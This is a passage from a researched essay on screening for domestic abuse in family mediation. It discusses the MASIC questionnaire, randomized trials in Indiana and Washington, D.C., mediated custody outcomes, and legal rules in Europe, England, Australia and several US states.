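The full MASIC asks about name-calling and public humiliation. The short form omits questions about emotional and verbal abuse but keeps some about coercive control. Its developers decided which questions to cut using item response theory, a statistical method that test designers also use to choose exam questions.

The method treats each answer as evidence about something nobody can observe directly, in this case the severity of the abuse. In a common version of the model, the probability that a person answers yes is

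P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the severity of the abuse a person has experienced, b is the severity at which half of people would answer yes, and a measures how sharply the question separates people below that level from people above it. The information a question provides at a given severity is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when half of people would say yes and falls toward zero when nearly everyone would give the same answer.

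Suppose 98% of severely abused parents would say yes to a question about name-calling and 50% to one about strangling. P × (1 − P) is about 0.02 for the first question and 0.25 for the second. If the two questions are equally sharp, the one about strangling provides about 13 times as much information about the severity of abuse at that level.

Insults are so common among separating couples that asking about them does little to identify the worst cases, and people in those cases usually report other kinds of abuse. Applegate's guidance acknowledges that emotional abuse can be as harmful as physical abuse. But because the short form omits insults, a parent whose partner belittled her for years could score zero if he did not threaten, hit or control her in the ways the form covers. She might find it very hard to refuse his proposals, and the mediator would have to learn that from her account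 of the relationship or from watching her negotiate.

### What mediators miss without a list

Ballard and colleagues tested how much abuse mediators recognized without a list of specific acts to ask about. They studied 61 cases at two clinics in southern Indiana, each involving a mother and a father. The researchers considered the mediators' existing screening procedure quite thorough. The mediators checked civil and criminal records, nearly always spoke to each parent alone, and asked about past conflicts and whether the parents were comfortable sitting together. A violence researcher and an advocate from a women's shelter also trained them on abuse every semester.

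The researchers randomly assigned 31 cases to this standard procedure. In the other 30, each parent also completed a one-page questionnaire about the other parent's behavior over the past 12 months. The researchers told parents that the mediators would not see their answers. After each case ended, the mediators recorded whether they believed or suspected that it involved domestic violence.

In 20 of the 30 cases with questionnaires, at least one parent reported physical violence. The mediators answered "no" in 11 of those 20, "yes" in six and "unsure" in three. When two mediators disagreed, the researchers counted the more suspicious answer, which makes the mediators look better at detecting violence. The mediators rarely suspected violence when neither parent reported it, answering "no" in eight of those ten cases and "unsure" in two. A parent reported being afraid in 14 cases, and the mediators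 answered "no" in half of them.

Although this was a randomized trial, its best-known result compares two sources of information about the same 30 cases. The randomized comparison tested whether filling in the questionnaire would lead parents to tell their mediators more, and there was no sign that it did. At least one mediator reported violence in six of the 30 cases with the questionnaire and ten of the 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even parents who had just described violence on paper apparently did not raise it with their mediators.

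Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as domestic violence. One mediator answered "unsure" although a mother had said that the father used to hit her. Another knew of an earlier protective order but had no pressing concerns because it was no longer in force. A checklist would help a mediator who had not heard about the violence, but it might help less if the mediator had heard and thought it no longer mattered. Minor incidents alone don't explain the result, since the pattern was the same when the researchers left out pushing and shoving.

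The estimate of about half is also rough, because with only 20 violent cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Law students mediated most of the cases, often in pairs, and experienced mediators might notice more. The two clinics served mostly white, low-income families in one part of Indiana. The groups also differed by chance in employment and legal representation, though neither seemed to affect whether mediators suspected violence.

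Suppose that 100 couples come to mediation and that 60 of them would report violence if someone took them through a list. If mediators miss half of those cases, 30 couples enter mediation with the violence unrecognized. In some of these couples, one parent once shoved the other and neither is afraid, while in others a parent fears for their life. The mediator has no reason to treat any of them differently from the 40 couples who would report no violence, some of whom will be hiding it.

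Parents can also exaggerate. Ballard and colleagues thought exaggeration was unlikely to explain their findings, because parents reported more abuse to researchers, who could not help them, than to the mediators they might have wanted to influence. Mediation in Indiana is also confidential, so a false report to a mediator would not reach the judge. In California's recommending model, where the mediator may advise the judge, a parent has more to gain from a false report. Reporting abuse is also riskier for a truthful parent under that model, because the mediator may see an accusation as hostility toward the other parent.

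### Finding more abuse and acting on it

The Washington, D.C., trial by Rossi and colleagues compared screening tools on a larger scale. Professional intake staff interviewed each parent separately, using either the MASIC or the court program's own screen, which had general questions about violence, serious injury, fear and weapons. The researchers counted how many of those four warning signs each couple had reported and treated three or more as high risk. A program officer made the final decision on whether to recommend joint mediation.

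| Result | MASIC | Program's own screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents reporting physical violence | 55% | 39% |
| Parents reporting injury | 36% | 12% |
| Parents reporting fear | 40% | 17% |
| Parents reporting a weapon | 13% | 10% |
| Couples at high risk | 53% | 26% |
| Couples not recommended for joint mediation | 27% | 22% |
| Couples at high risk and not recommended for joint mediation | 21% | 11% |

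People reported more violence, injury and fear on the MASIC than on the other screen. The difference for weapons was small and could be due to chance, perhaps because both tools had only one question about them. Part of the gap in injuries arose because the MASIC counted scratches, while the question on the other screen was about serious injury. But people interpreted "serious" very loosely, and one answer staff recorded was a broken heart. When the researchers counted only severe injuries on the MASIC, the other screen's general question produced more reports of injury.

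The officer found twice as many high-risk couples with the MASIC interview as with the general screen. This changed which couples he kept out of joint mediation, but he did not keep out significantly more overall. Of every 100 couples who had the MASIC interview, 53 were at high risk. He advised against joint sessions for 21 of these and recommended joint mediation for the other 32, despite knowing about the warning signs. Of every 100 couples who had the general screen, he recommended joint mediation for about 15 he knew to be at high risk. But because the researchers assigned couples at random, the general-screen group probably included many more high-risk couples whom the MASIC would have identified.

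The officer also seems to have applied a different threshold depending on the tool. When couples reported all four warning signs on the general screen, he advised against joint mediation in six of nine cases. When they reported all four on the MASIC, he did so in 12 of 29. The cases that come to light through general questions may be worse. He may also have become more tolerant as reports became more common, or felt that the program could not turn so many couples away. The numbers are small, and they reflect one man's decisions.

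Programs differ widely in the share of cases with reported violence that they exclude. Rossi and colleagues cite a study of 965 divorcing couples in which about 60% reported physical violence on a checklist of acts, and mediators screened out only 7% of those. In another study, mediators judged 36% of 81 cases with reported domestic violence unsuitable. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how dangerous the cases were or what precautions the mediators took. *The Family Court–Based Stepping Stones Model of Triage* argues that screening should lead to a fuller assessment of the risk and then to a plan for managing it. That seems right, because a mediator who has only a list of past acts still doesn't know how to make the next meeting safe.

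### How many mediators screen

Surveys have found that many programs screen for abuse but fewer do it well. Ballard and colleagues summarize a 1995 survey of 149 mediation programs in which 80% said they screened for violence, but only half interviewed the parties separately and asked directly about violent behavior. According to Rossi and colleagues, a 2007 survey of 94 community mediation centers in North America found that 65 screened in some way, but only 36 had a formal questionnaire or interview. Staff at the other 29 asked about abuse without standard questions or just watched for signs of it.

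In a more recent survey by Roselle Wissler and Art Hinshaw, only 11% of family mediators had screened or seen screening results before mediation, according to Feinstein's *New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (2023). The older surveys asked programs about their procedures, while this one asked individual mediators, so the result doesn't prove that screening has declined. But a program's written procedure protects Claire only if someone follows it and tells her mediator the result. Justice Canada's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, drawing on 17 interviews, found that screening was common among mediators and less common among family lawyers, who tended to do it informally. *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation* (2021) notes that California and Michigan have tried to develop better methods, while most American states have not.

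Resolution Systems Institute, a Chicago organization that works on court mediation, proposed an online screening tool after reviewing existing screens, surveying practitioners and consulting mediators and survivors' advocates. *Considering an Online Pre-Mediation Tool to Screen for Intimate Partner Violence* (Slepak-Cherney and Yates, 2019) describes a tool that would guide mediators through the interview, help them decide whether to proceed and suggest changes to the session. It would have to be free and require little training, because new and occasional mediators needed it most. The online MASIC-S, which is free and calculates the score automatically, now does much of what the institute proposed.

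*Grant Helps RSI's Eviction Mediation Program Better Serve Domestic Violence Victims* (Henry, 2025) describes how the institute later tried the MASIC-S in its own eviction program in Kane County, Illinois. Staff added three questions about abuse to the intake process and used the MASIC-S when the answers raised concern. They screened about 500 cases and identified 13 involving domestic violence. In nine of these they changed the mediation, most often by keeping the parties in separate video rooms. They dropped the MASIC-S after about six months because it took more than an hour, it recommended much the same steps they would have taken anyway, and they worried that the questions were retraumatizing people whom they could not immediately help.

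These objections apply only partly to divorce. The MASIC-S is for current or former partners in family cases, whereas the other party in an eviction is usually a landlord. Knowing how a tenant's former boyfriend treated her may help staff find her housing or legal help, but it is less useful for judging whether she can negotiate with the landlord. The worries about time and distress do apply to divorce. Applegate recommends screening at least a week before negotiations, partly because some parents will realize only during the interview that what happened to them was abuse. The Indiana questionnaire usually took only a few minutes, so a program short of staff could start with something similar and interview parents further if their answers were worrying. Bingham and colleagues found in Nebraska that mediators also tend to overlook some of survivors' concerns about the process.

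### Screening and party choice

Non-directive mediators may be reluctant to bring their own questions, but they can still screen for abuse, because asking Claire whether Martin has threatened her makes no decision for her. *Safety Screening in Family Mediation* (Getz, 2008), a discussion paper for mediators in British Columbia, describes screening as a way to check whether both parties can make their own decisions during the mediation. On this view, a mediator committed to self-determination has a stronger reason to screen than one who mainly wants a settlement.

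How a program responds to a positive result matters more. Getz says some jurisdictions exclude cases with evidence of abuse, and notes an alternative that lets victims opt out. Getz also argues that mediators should try to adapt the process for people who want to use it. Hatch, in *Moving Beyond Screening*, objects that the traditional practice of screening out violent cases presumes that mediation would harm victims rather than benefit them. A program that automatically turns Claire away because she reports violence overrides her choice, and she may regret answering honestly. It could instead explain the risks and offer her options she might not have known about, such as separate rooms, a supporter or a referral to court.

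Applegate's guidance is close to this second approach, but it leaves the final decision to the screener. A mediator should not make a frightened parent start or continue mediation. If Claire wants to mediate, however, the screener should not promise that she can, because the danger may be too great or she may be unable to decide freely. Refusing her because she cannot decide freely is consistent with self-determination only if the screener is right about her. The mediator is entitled to withdraw from a session they believe to be dangerous, but if a court program is the only mediation a parent can afford, withdrawing has much the same effect as banning that parent from mediation.

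The guidance conflicts more sharply with Martin's right to an informed choice. If Claire's interview convinces the screener that mediation is unsafe, the screener may still give Martin a shortened interview. Following the script, the screener tells him that his answers will help decide whether mediation takes place, despite having already ruled it out. The deception is meant to stop him from working out what Claire said. It is justified if he is dangerous, because her safety matters more than his interest in knowing why mediation was refused. But a mediator who follows this script can't also claim to support both parents' informed decisions equally.

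Turning Claire away and misleading Martin would both be easier to defend if screeners knew which couples would be safer in court. When Rossi and colleagues published their trial in 2015, no one had used families' later outcomes to develop scoring rules for these screens.

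## The randomized trial of mediation after violence

The court mediation program in Washington, D.C., where Rossi and colleagues compared screening interviews, used to send couples with a history of serious abuse back to a judge. Around 2010, according to Applegate, Adams and colleagues (2019) in *New Services for Families in the DC Superior Court*, its staff began to question whether survivors were really unable to negotiate and whether court was any safer for them. With researchers from Indiana and Arizona, they set up a trial that randomly assigned these couples to court or to one of two protected kinds of mediation. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021) reported the immediate results in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether mediation was safe for parents reporting this much violence.

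### Who took part

Staff interviewed each parent alone, using the MASIC, and considered a couple for the trial if the reported violence made an ordinary joint session unsuitable. They did not use a cutoff score. Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Custody Decisions*, explain that no existing data could justify one and that experienced staff wanted to keep using their judgment. Staff paid particular attention to weapons and other risk factors for homicide, injuries, worsening violence, and a parent's fear of the other parent or of mediating.

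The trial included cases of serious violence, but the researchers excluded couples who needed emergency help because someone was in immediate danger, and couples with an open child abuse case. They also excluded cases in which a parent was in prison, was acutely psychotic, lived too far away, or faced criminal charges that would interfere with mediation. They left out same-sex couples because a pilot had found too few to analyze. Both parents had to be adults who were comfortable speaking English. A couple with a civil protection order could take part only if both parents and the judge agreed to modify it temporarily so that they could attend.

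A coordinator then met each parent separately and asked for consent. Both parents agreed in 58.6% of eligible cases. In those cases, the coordinator opened the next sealed envelope, containing an assignment from a computer-generated list, so staff could not steer the most frightened parents toward the option the staff thought safest. By the article's count, 67 cases returned to court, 64 went to shuttle mediation and 65 went to videoconference mediation.

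Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck's description of the archived data lists the same 67 court cases but only 49 shuttle and 50 videoconference cases, and doesn't account for the missing 30. At least some of the results seem to come from the smaller groups, because the published agreement rate for shuttle mediation, 43%, fits 21 cases out of 49 but no whole number out of 64. If the missing couples never began mediation, leaving them out would weaken the comparison, because couples who drop out may be more frightened or more hostile than those who stay.

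### The two formats

The shuttle mediators had to keep the parents in separate rooms throughout, so the parents never saw or spoke to each other. In videoconference mediation, the parents and the mediator sat in three separate rooms and could see and hear one another on screens. The mediator took regular breaks to check that each parent wanted to continue, and could switch to sound only or speak to each parent separately. Either parent could turn off the video at any time.

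According to *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* (Shack, 2021), the videoconference mediators held a private video meeting with at least one parent in 72% of cases, often because someone was behaving badly or needed time to take in what was happening. In 41% of cases, they met a parent privately in person, mostly to get forms signed.

The format would matter to Claire, because on a screen Martin could still give her the kind of private signal that Fischer and colleagues described.

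The building had guards, a metal detector and panic buttons. Parents arrived and left at different times, with staff escorting them, and used rooms in separate secured suites. The mediators were experienced but had mostly run joint sessions, so the researchers gave them a manual, two days of extra training and monthly telephone consultations. In *Preparing Mediators to Mediate Cases Reporting High IPV*, Applegate, Beck and colleagues (2021) say they believe this was the first such training program in mediation. They consulted domestic violence advocates while preparing the program.

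The parents could discuss custody, parenting time, child support, divorce and related matters, but the program's rules barred them from discussing whether the abuse had happened. Cobb had criticized mediators for turning accounts of violence into negotiable needs. This program excluded the question, but only after hearing each parent's account in private and using those accounts to decide how the parents would meet. Any agreement went to a judge for approval.

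### The immediate results

Parents completed a survey as soon as their case ended. Those assigned to mediation felt safer and less fearful than those assigned to court, and were more satisfied with the process. The article's abstract and Shack's summary give the direction of these differences but not their size, though they report some other results more exactly.

| Result | Mediation | Court | Difference |
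| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents who thought the process was appropriate for their case | 87% | 76% | 11 points |
| Final document covers communication between the parents | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| Final document limits disputes in front of the children | 44% | 14% | 30 points |
| Final document includes aspirations, such as keeping discussions civil | 38% | 8% | 30 points |
| Final document limits passing messages through a child | 35% | 10% | 25 points |

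Court cases also took three times as long to reach a final resolution. A faster resolution can protect a weaker parent, because a parent who can't afford a long case may give in just to end it, and an abuser can use repeated hearings to keep contact going.

Parents across the groups were about equally satisfied with the outcome itself, and about as likely to say the process had helped resolve the issues. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in legal custody, physical custody or parenting time, and few in safety terms such as supervised exchanges of the children. A clause asking both parents to be civil won't do much to restrain a man like Martin, though it may help an ordinary quarrelling couple.

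The custody results do not establish that mediators got abused parents the same terms as judges would have, because judges probably decided many of the mediated cases too. Only 43% of shuttle cases and 22% of videoconference cases reached agreement, which left about two thirds of the couples who mediated without one. The researchers coded whichever document finally resolved each case, whether a mediated agreement or a court order, so the similarity in custody terms is partly a similarity between two sets of judges' orders.

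The clearest difference between the two formats is in their agreement rates, though with about 50 cases in each group the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 39 points. Some couples may have quarrelled once they could see each other, and some frightened parents may have found it harder to think. Shuttle mediators, who carried every message, may also have had more room to soften a demand or press a compromise, as the British mediators in Greatbatch and Dingwall's recordings did. A higher agreement rate is an improvement only if the parents agreed freely, and a parent who leaves without signing may have made proper use of her right of exit.

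Mediators felt equally safe in both formats but preferred shuttle mediation. They judged the format appropriate in 90% of shuttle cases and 78% of videoconference cases, but thought a different approach would have been better in 35% of shuttle cases and 58% of videoconference cases. Parents' ratings of safety and satisfaction did not differ between the two formats. According to Applegate, Adams and colleagues, some parents would have liked to be in the same room, even in cases with a protection order, while others were glad that shuttle mediation let them think about a proposal without interruption.

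### A year later

Most of the advantage of mediation had disappeared when the researchers telephoned the parents a year after they entered the trial. In *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution*, Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021) report no significant differences between the groups in satisfaction with the process, continuing violence, conflict, quality of parenting, or how well parents and children were coping. Legal records showed similar rates of return to court and of charges for violence. The researchers concluded that these results did not clearly favor mediation or litigation.

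There were two exceptions. Parents who had gone to court reported more social support than those who had mediated, and parents in the videoconference group reported more post-traumatic stress symptoms from the violence than those in the shuttle group. With so many outcomes compared, one or two differences could easily arise by chance. I would not dismiss the difference in stress symptoms, though, because the videoconference parents, unlike the shuttle parents, had to see and hear each other.

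Finding no significant difference also does not show that the routes are equally safe. Suppose that 20% of court cases led to a further violent incident within the year. A trial of this size would have about four chances in five of detecting a rate of 40% after mediation, but only about one in three of detecting a rate of 30%. Mediation could therefore have made further violence noticeably more or less common without the researchers detecting it. Criminal charges also miss unreported violence.

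The timing also complicates the interviews. Because court cases took so much longer, some parents in the court group had only recently finished when the researchers called, and the researchers had a separate interview for those who still had no final decision.

### What the trial compared

All the parents in the trial, including those who returned to court, had been willing to mediate and had consented knowing that they had a two-thirds chance of being assigned to it. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues stress that their findings do not support compulsory mediation for such families, and the trial does not answer Grillo's complaint about forcing women to attend. Either parent could keep a case out of the trial by refusing, so the couples who declined may have included many of the most frightened parents. A controlling partner could also have dictated the other's consent.

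Willingness to mediate may also have affected the satisfaction ratings. Parents knew which group they were in, and those who had hoped to mediate but were sent back to court had some reason to be disappointed. Their disappointment could explain part of the early gap in satisfaction, and perhaps why the gap was gone a year later.

Parents who mediated may have felt safer as much because of the separate rooms, escorts and staggered departures as because of mediation itself. If a court offered the same precautions at its hearings, litigants might feel just as safe there. The trial tested mediation and these precautions together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The findings also don't apply to joint sessions, which nobody in the trial attended, or to programs with fewer guards and less training.

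The trial's main limitation for the dispute between Bush and Folger and their critics is that the researchers randomized the room arrangements but not the mediator's attitude to power. The same mediators worked in both formats, and the researchers did not assign couples to mediators by whether the mediator would question a lopsided concession or accept it. If Claire had offered Martin the whole school week through a shuttle mediator, the published results would not show whether questioning her offer or accepting it protected her better.

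Neither the Washington trial nor its follow-up tested transformative mediation. Transformative mediators try to improve how the parties interact, and shuttle mediation leaves them little to work with because the parties never speak to each other. Videoconferencing allows more interaction, so a fair test could use it. Researchers would screen every couple, keep them in separate rooms, and randomly assign them to a transformative mediator or to one who balances power. They could then compare the terms of the agreements and any later violence. Bush and Folger's claim that a weaker party is at only slight risk of injustice needs a test of this kind before anyone applies it to abuse cases.

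### Agreements with and without violence

Most other research on outcomes is observational. It compares the agreements reached by couples who reported violence with those reached by couples who reported less or none. According to *Does Level of Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse Predict the Content*, the earlier studies found few consistent differences in the agreements' terms. Mathis and Tanner (1998), for example, studied 149 couples in Texas. The mother got sole custody in 40% of the cases with violence and 33% of those without. Visits were restricted in 17% of the cases with violence and 3% of those without, but 57% of the couples reporting violence still agreed to some form of shared or split physical custody.

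The evidence on whether violence prevents agreement is mixed. Studies in Maine and Ohio found no significant effect. In an Indiana clinic, 45% of cases with evidence of violence reached full agreement, compared with 70% of the others. All of these studies measured violence loosely.

*Analysis of Mediation Agreements of Families*, the Arizona study by Beck, Walsh and Weston, used detailed questions about specific acts of abuse. The overall level of abuse was unrelated to the terms of the agreements. The most common arrangement, in 59% of cases, gave the mother primary physical custody and both parents joint legal custody, so they shared authority over major decisions such as schooling. Only 6.5% of agreements between couples reporting abuse provided for supervised parenting time or limited contact between the parents.

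A study of 965 couples in Pima County, Arizona, by some of the same researchers found somewhat more adjustment. The National Institute of Justice reports that where violence was most severe, about half of the agreements contained restrictions. That is far above 6.5%, but about half still contained none. Only about 19% of all the couples received any safety accommodation during mediation, most often because someone had asked for one, which works poorly for a parent who is afraid to ask.

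*Does Level of Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse Predict the Content* covered 105 clinic cases, of which 71 reached agreement. Higher levels of violence or abuse predicted differences in many terms, including exchanges of the children, safety restrictions and referrals to counseling, which suggests that some parents got terms suited to their situation. But parents were also more likely to share legal custody when the father had been more abusive. With so many terms and only 71 agreements, some of these associations may be due to chance. The custody finding is still worrying, because it is what one would expect if abusive fathers were getting their way.

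### What similar terms can mean

If abused parents leave mediation with agreements similar to other parents', a defender of mediation can argue that the abused parents bargained effectively. Bryan's theory of bargaining would predict worse terms for them, but the custody figures mostly don't show this.

But these parents may need different terms. Suppose Claire and a neighbor both leave with the usual Arizona arrangement, in which the children live with the mother and the parents share legal custody. The arrangement suits the neighbor, who has never been afraid of her former husband. The same terms protect Claire much less, because she needs someone else to hand over the children, and joint legal custody gives Martin a reason to contact her about every school form and dental appointment.

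A third possibility is that the terms reflect little bargaining. When well over half of couples settle on the same arrangement, they may be following local custom or what they expect a judge to order. A mother may also have had good reason not to seek restrictions, if she judged that asking for supervision would make the father more dangerous. In the Pima County study, formal findings of domestic violence were rare but came with additional restrictions when they existed. An official finding may have given the victim something to rely on, or perhaps only the worst cases produced one.

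### How ordinary court programs compare

*Divorce Mediation and Domestic Violence* (Pearson, 1997) suggests that the Washington precautions were unusual. Pearson surveyed 136 administrators of court mediation programs in 31 states, interviewed 34 administrators by telephone and visited five programs where mediation was compulsory in law or in practice. Administrators said that nearly all the programs (96%) used special techniques in cases with violence. Yet at least 30% did not use shuttle mediation or two mediators working together, the techniques mediators most favored for these cases. In programs that did use shuttle mediation, mediators rarely kept the parents apart for the whole session, which every shuttle mediator in Washington had to do.

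Mediators told Pearson that they became more directive when they knew of violence. Some threatened to send an intimidating parent back to court, and some spoke on behalf of a client, which they called "voice over". Several programs had also stopped judging mediators by how many agreements they produced. In Tucson, 57% of cases reached agreement after the first session, down from at least 90% in the early years of compulsory mediation. Staff there had come to accept failure to agree as a result in cases involving violence. This brought them closer to Bush and Folger's position, although intervening more took them further from it.

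In Chicago, parents had agreed to joint legal custody in 29% of 80 cases with domestic violence and 36% of 149 without it. Pearson calls this difference significant, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. A quarter of the Chicago couples with a history of violence left mediation with supervised or restricted visits. In Orange County, California, 17 of 51 agreements in such cases had a third party monitor visits or exchanges. Both rates are several times the 6.5% in Arizona. Part of the gap is probably due to whom each study counted, since almost every Arizona couple reported some abuse, but programs that looked for danger may also have written more protection into their agreements.

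Pearson did not survey clients about what happened afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the special techniques worked. It does suggest what returning to court could involve. One administrator said that judges would tell parents to work out a plan in the hallway, and a judge said that colleagues "hate victims", though they would deny it. These are individual opinions from the 1990s, but if they were even partly accurate, a finding that mediation did no worse than court would be only modest reassurance.

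The people the precautions were meant to protect sometimes disagreed with those who designed them. Pearson describes an Alaska pilot program that the legislature barred from serving abused women. This excluded more than 60% of prospective users, and many of the excluded women thought the bar harmed them. In Tucson, by contrast, a woman who had disclosed abuse was hurt that the mediators showed no reaction, not even a "knowing look", and another victim felt the mediators had encouraged her to confront her former husband.

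## What laws and professional standards require

The Alaska legislature excluded abused women from its pilot mediation program, even if they wanted to take part. Many lawmakers have chosen milder rules. Some forbid courts from forcing abused parents to mediate. Others let victims claim an exemption, require the mediator to assess each case, or order mediation with safeguards. Nearly all of these rules protect victims only after someone recognizes the abuse.

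### Europe's ban on compulsion

The Istanbul Convention is a 2011 European treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. Article 48 requires states to prohibit compulsory mediation and other compulsory alternatives to court in relation to the violence the treaty covers. The treaty has been in force for the European Union since October 2023, according to Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Mandatory Family Mediation Schemes in the Context of the Istanbul Convention* (2025).

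The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* gives the drafters' reasons. They accepted that alternatives to court work well in many disputes, but held that victims of this kind of violence can never take part on equal terms, because the abuse leaves them ashamed and helpless while the perpetrator feels powerful. They also feared the "re-privatisation" of domestic violence, meaning that it would again be treated as a private family matter. They concluded that the state must give victims access to a neutral judge who applies the law.

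If victims can "never" negotiate as equals, as the drafters say, voluntary mediation would be unfair to them too, but Article 48 leaves Claire free to choose it. The rule is easier to defend than that claim, which ignores the differences among victims that Murphy and Rubinson describe. A ban on compulsory mediation is justified even if only some victims can't negotiate freely, because courts can't reliably tell which ones.

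Article 48 doesn't specify who identifies these cases or what evidence they need. Kluwer Mediation Blog interprets the ban as applying when one partner reports abuse. Under that interpretation, a state could require separating parents to mediate unless one of them reported abuse, so a victim who told nobody would have to attend. *The Implementation of Mandatory Family Mediation Schemes* describes the difficulty of reconciling such schemes with the treaty. A state could avoid this difficulty by making family mediation voluntary for everyone. Victims who hadn't reported abuse would then not be forced to attend, but other families would lose any benefits of compulsory mediation.

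### Claiming an exemption in England and Wales

Parents in England and Wales don't have to mediate. But under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3A*, anyone who wants a court order about children or money after a separation must normally first attend a short meeting with a trained mediator, who explains the alternatives to court and considers whether any would suit. The other parent is expected to attend too, and may go separately.

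The court can't order the parents to mediate after that, but it must consider at every stage whether an alternative to court would be appropriate, and it can adjourn the case to give them time to try one. If Claire then refuses, her refusal will not affect the judge's decision about the children or the house, but the judge may count it against her when deciding who pays the legal costs.

An applicant can skip the first meeting by claiming a domestic abuse exemption and attaching evidence, which the court checks. The practice direction lists 21 acceptable kinds of evidence, including an arrest, a protective injunction, a doctor's letter about injuries consistent with abuse, and a letter confirming that a refuge turned the victim away. The applicant does not have to send this evidence to the other parent. If the court finds the claim invalid, it can direct the applicant to attend the meeting.

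Twenty of the 21 kinds of evidence depend on a record or letter from a court, the police, a professional or a support organization. If Claire has told nobody, she probably has none of these. The last kind covers any evidence that demonstrates abuse relating to financial matters. An email in which Martin ordered her to leave her job might help, but she would have to recognize his conduct as abuse and know that she could claim an exemption for it.

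If a victim claims nothing, the mediator is responsible for finding the abuse. The Family Mediation Council (2025), which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, requires them to look for abuse in every case and direct people elsewhere when mediation is unsuitable. In April 2025, however, the council acknowledged that nobody had published an assessment resource designed for these mediators, who were adapting tools from other professions. Mediators had a duty to look for abuse but no common method, so a victim's protection depended heavily on which mediator she saw. The council's *Standards for all Registered Mediators* now include screening guidance and a toolkit.

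### Assessment by the practitioner in Australia

Australian parents must normally attempt "family dispute resolution" (in practice, mediation with an accredited practitioner) before a court will consider a parenting application. Claire could avoid mediation in two ways.

She could ask the court for an exemption. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia grants one if satisfied there are reasonable grounds to believe a party has committed family violence or may do so. She would have to file an affidavit, a sworn written statement, and a court registrar would decide. If the registrar refused, the court would reject her parenting application until she had complied.

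Australian regulations that took effect in April 2025 require practitioners to determine whether sessions are appropriate, both at the start and as they continue (Australian Government, 2025). Practitioners must consider whether anything impairs a party's ability to negotiate freely, including past or present violence, safety concerns, unequal bargaining power, poor health and undue influence. They may proceed only if they judge the sessions appropriate, and must stop if either party asks.

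Violence doesn't automatically rule out mediation. The explanatory statement to the Australian Attorney-General's *Family Law (Family Dispute Resolution Practitioners) Regulations 2025* (2025) leaves practitioners to weigh the risks against anything that might reduce them, such as separate rooms, a support person or the time since the violence. The regulations also make this assessment part of the dispute resolution process, so its confidentiality rules protect what a parent says during the assessment. This gives Claire one less reason to keep quiet, although she may still fear what Martin will do if he finds out what she said.

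A practitioner who misses the violence at intake and learns of it during a session can stop and issue a certificate that allows the parents to go to court. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Section 60I certificates for family dispute resolution*, the practitioner doesn't have to give reasons. But the certificate issued when the process becomes inappropriate part-way through differs from the one issued when parents try and fail to agree, which could give Martin a clue to the reason.

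A practitioner can act on unequal bargaining power even if the violence never comes to light. Someone who sees Claire give way on five points in an hour has a reason to pause, even without knowing she is afraid. This is an advantage over an exemption that depends on proof of abuse.

However, the regulations limit how the practitioner can help Claire. A practitioner who is not also a lawyer may give legal advice only on procedure, and the Australian Attorney-General warns that advice tailored to one party would create an unfair negotiating position. So the practitioner can change the arrangements, suggest that Claire see a lawyer, or refuse to continue, but cannot advise her on what the law would give her. This limited role is closer to Bush and Folger's view of the mediator than to Haynes's.

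Leaving can also be risky for Claire. She can end a session at any time, but if the practitioner certifies that she made no genuine effort, the court may order her to pay costs. The Attorney-General's Department advises that refusing to change position does not by itself prove a lack of effort. A frightened parent who leaves without explaining herself still has to rely on the practitioner to understand why she left.

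In both England and Australia, mediators decide whether a case is suitable for mediation, so inadequate training or screening undermines consent as well as safety. A mediator who fails to notice coercion will treat a coerced parent's attendance as her own choice. Australian practitioners must complete 24 hours of professional development every two years, including some training on family violence, but the regulations set no minimum number of hours for that training.

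### Court-ordered mediation in American states

In California, parents who contest custody or visitation must attend mediation. Under section 3181 of the state's Family Code, a parent who has a protective order, or who alleges domestic violence in a sworn declaration, can require the mediator to see the parents separately and at separate times, even if nobody has ruled on the allegation. That parent must still attend, and under the recommending model the mediator may still advise the judge.

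Other states allow some parents to avoid mediation. Richard McCutcheon compares three of their rules in *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation*.

| State | Effect of domestic violence on court-ordered mediation | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Separate sessions, but no exemption | The parent who alleges violence or has a protective order |
| Montana | No mediation unless both parties formally consent | The parties |
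| North Carolina | The court may waive mediation for good cause | The judge |
| Florida | No mediation after a showing of past violence | The judge |

Florida's statute bars mediation only if a party asks and the judge finds that the history of violence would compromise the mediation, so McCutcheon's description of the rule as a "total bar" is too broad.

McCutcheon prefers Montana's approach because it lets victims choose. He would abolish North Carolina's, arguing that judges vary in how well they understand abuse and that busy courts have an interest in sending cases to mediation. Those are good reasons not to leave the decision entirely to judges. But he also thinks mediation is never appropriate after severe abuse, even if the victim consents, so someone would still have to decide which abuse is severe. He expects the MASIC to make this decision objective, but the guidance for its short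 form leaves it to the screener. His claim about severe abuse also goes beyond the evidence, because the Washington trial's results after a year did not clearly favor court.

None of these four rules helps a parent whose abuse nobody has mentioned or noticed. Ohio requires its courts to have a screening procedure but, as McCutcheon points out, does not specify its form. A court could apparently comply by asking one vague question. McCutcheon also reports that mediators without a screening tool have missed violence even when the case file expressly alleged it.

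### Lawyers who recommend mediation

Pressure to mediate can begin with a client's own lawyer. Canada's Divorce Act requires lawyers to encourage clients to try alternatives to court where appropriate. Cross (2021), in *Mediation Should Not Be Default Resolution Process in Cases of Abuse*, objects that lawyers have this duty but no duty to screen for violence first.

Pamela Cross, a feminist lawyer, does not want to rule out mediation. Some women she has worked with found it helpful after leaving an abusive partner, partly because they thought he was more likely to respect an agreement he had helped to write. But she worries about how a woman's lawyer presents it. Someone who has lived under coercive control may agree with anyone in authority, including her own lawyer. If her lawyer describes mediation as the preferred option, she may feel that declining would make her a bad parent.

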